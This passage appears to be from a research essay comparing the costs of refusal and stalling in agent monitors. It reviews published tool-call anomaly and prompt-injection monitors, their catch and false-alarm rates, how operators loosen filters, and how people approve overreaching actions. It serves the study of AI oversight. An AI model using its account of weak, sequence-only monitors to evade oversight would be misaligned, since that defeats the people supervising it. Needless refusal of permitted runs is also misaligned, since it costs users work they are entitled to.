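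If operators respond to stalls by loosening the filter, the general automaton has to lead to harm more often before refusal is the better choice. Suppose they do this after 38% of stalls, a figure borrowed from the study of how administrators fix refused access, and each loosened filter causes harm 2% of the time. This adds 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.38 to the tree's expected loss, for a total of 0.88. Refusal is then the better choice only if the general automaton leads to harm in more than about 0.9% of runs.

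This calculation counts each loosening only once, but the effect builds up if the filter stays loose. Each run with the strict filter has a 0.5 × 0.38 = 19% chance of ending in a loosening, so there is an 88% chance that the filter has been loosened by the end of ten runs. After that, the robot doesn't stall, but it causes harm in 2% of its runs. In the long run, the tree is the better choice only if the general automaton would have caused harm in more than 2% of runs.

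| Assumptions | Expected loss per run with the tree | Refusal is better if the general automaton leads to harm in more than |
|---|---|---|
| Half of valid runs stall, no loosening | 0.50 | 0.5% of runs |
| 38% of stalls lead to one use of a loosened filter | 0.88 | 0.9% |
| Loosened filters stay loose, in the long run | 2.00 | 2% |
| Half of runs stall with the panel open, at a cost of 10 each | 5.00 | 5% |
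| Only 5% of runs stall, no loosening | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| Half of runs stall, and a harm costs 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.005% |

The last row is the strongest case for refusal. When a harm is 10,000 times as bad as a stall, even a general automaton that leads to harm in one run out of 10,000 is worse than a tree that stalls in half its runs. The case is weaker if the filter is often loosened, because any harm the loosened filter lets through is also 10,000 times as bad as a stall.

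The comparison also assumes that the tree is harmless. If a recorded run was unsafe, or a false label hides a live panel, the tree causes harm too. A general automaton that accepts every recorded ordering has the same risks, so the benefit of refusal is only the harm it prevents in unrecorded orderings. In the servicing job, the automaton written from the constraints accepts no ordering that opens a live panel, as long as the labels are right. Compared with that automaton, the tree stalls without preventing any additional harm.

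### How strongly an unfamiliar ordering signals harm

Computer-security researchers have long built monitors that learn a program's normal sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) and flag unfamiliar ones. A language-model agent's tool calls form a similar record. In both cases, a monitor should be judged by how much more often it flags harmful runs than harmless ones.

For a prefix tree, this ratio depends on coverage. If the tree rejects every harmful ordering, the ratio is 1 divided by the missing mass, which is the share of valid runs the tree also rejects. For a tree built from three of 15 equally likely orderings, the missing mass is 80%, so a harmful run is only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to be refused as a valid one. At 95% coverage, the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20.

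If one run in 1,000 would be harmful, about 0.13% of the three-run tree's refusals are correct, compared with about 2% for the tree with 95% coverage. If a harm is 100 times as bad as a stall, refusing is worthwhile only when more than 1% of refusals are correct, so only the tree with 95% coverage meets the threshold. A tree with few recordings therefore refuses most often, and its refusals are the least informative.

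Refusal would clearly be right for a robot that tried unrecorded orderings at random, because about half of those orderings involve opening a live panel. The value of refusal depends largely on how well the agent chooses orderings without the automaton's help.

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that learns from normal runs of tool-using agents. In one test, an agent reads a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may reasonably visit orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The monitor identifies such interchangeable steps, splits each run into smaller units, and checks whether every unit appeared in the normal runs. A language model then checks whether the contents make sense, since a familiar sequence could still send a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

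With its best language model on this task, the monitor caught 141 of 150 runs with unseen, malicious sequences and 148 of 150 with familiar sequences but abnormal contents. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 3% of ordinary runs. Removing the step that splits runs into units raised that rate to 49%. With a second language model, removing the step raised the rate from 8% to 74%, and the monitor then flagged ordinary runs more often than abnormal ones. Splitting the runs also gave the language model clearer rules to check, so harmless reorderings may not explain the whole increase.

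Liu and colleagues also tried the monitor on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in a company's code. It caught 132 of 140 planted sequence errors, such as writing the report before running the code to verify the findings. But the unseen sequences in the hospital test were designed to be malicious. The results show that the monitor can recognise such sequences, but they don't measure how often an unseen sequence in everyday use would be harmful.

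*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this overlap with a system that looks for signs of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the data an agent reads to make it do something the user never requested. One check gives a warning if an action follows another that it has never followed in a legitimate run. They report that single checks like this miss too many attacks and flag too many legitimate runs, so the system combines several. It also tracks where the value in each call came from and sends doubtful cases to a language model. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs.

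On a larger set of runs generated for the study, the version with a trained classifier allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, and a version with combined rules allowed 89.3%. Both blocked more than 95% of attacks. The classifier did worst with shopping and GitHub agents, where legitimate actions often depend on text written by strangers. The system learned from examples of attacks as well as legitimate runs, so it had more information than a prefix tree built only from successes.

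The automata of Cho and colleagues test unfamiliarity more directly, though mostly as a predictor of task failure rather than harm. The share of a run that the automaton could replay predicted failure no better than chance. Almost all runs replayed completely, and the automata had learned from failed runs as well as successful ones. A surprise score for each step, low for common transitions and high for rare ones, worked much better. A classifier that combined these scores with other features of each state reached an AUROC of up to 0.94, and 0.89 on a dataset of runs labeled safe or unsafe. A prefix tree only accepts or rejects each run, so it discards information about how common each transition is.

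Their simpler monitor stops a bug-fixing agent's run early when it detects repetitive behaviour. It caught 95.5% of failing runs, but it also flagged about 84% of successful ones, as calculated from its published precision. Because 84.3% of all runs failed, flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score.

The table compares these monitors by the ratio used above for the prefix tree. The definition of a bad run differs from row to row.

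| Monitor | Bad runs | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, early stopping | Failed tasks | 95.5% | 84% | 1.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, runs not split into units | Planted anomalies | 90% | 49% | 1.9 |
| Zavrak, contents of calls | Attacks | 77% | 11% | 7 |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Successful injections | 94% | 5% | 19 |
| Liu and colleagues, full version | Planted anomalies | 96% | 3% | 29 |

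The three monitors with the highest ratios all examine the contents of the calls or where they came from, rather than relying on the order of steps alone.

Even with a high ratio, most alarms are false when harm is rare. In Zavrak's data, 86% of sessions contain an attack, but in ordinary use the share might be one in 1,000. Then a monitor with the error rates Sequeira and colleagues report would block about 50 of every 1,000 runs, 49 of them by mistake.

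The monitor could still be worth having. If a stall counts as a loss of 1 and a harm as a loss of 100, the expected loss over 1,000 runs is 100 without the monitor and about 56 with it. Of that 56, 50 comes from blocked runs and 6 from attacks that get through. This assumes that operators never override a block. If they approve blocked attacks along with everything else, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears once they approve about 47% of the blocked attacks. In Yan's experiment, people approved 40% of overreaching actions in one group and 67% in another.
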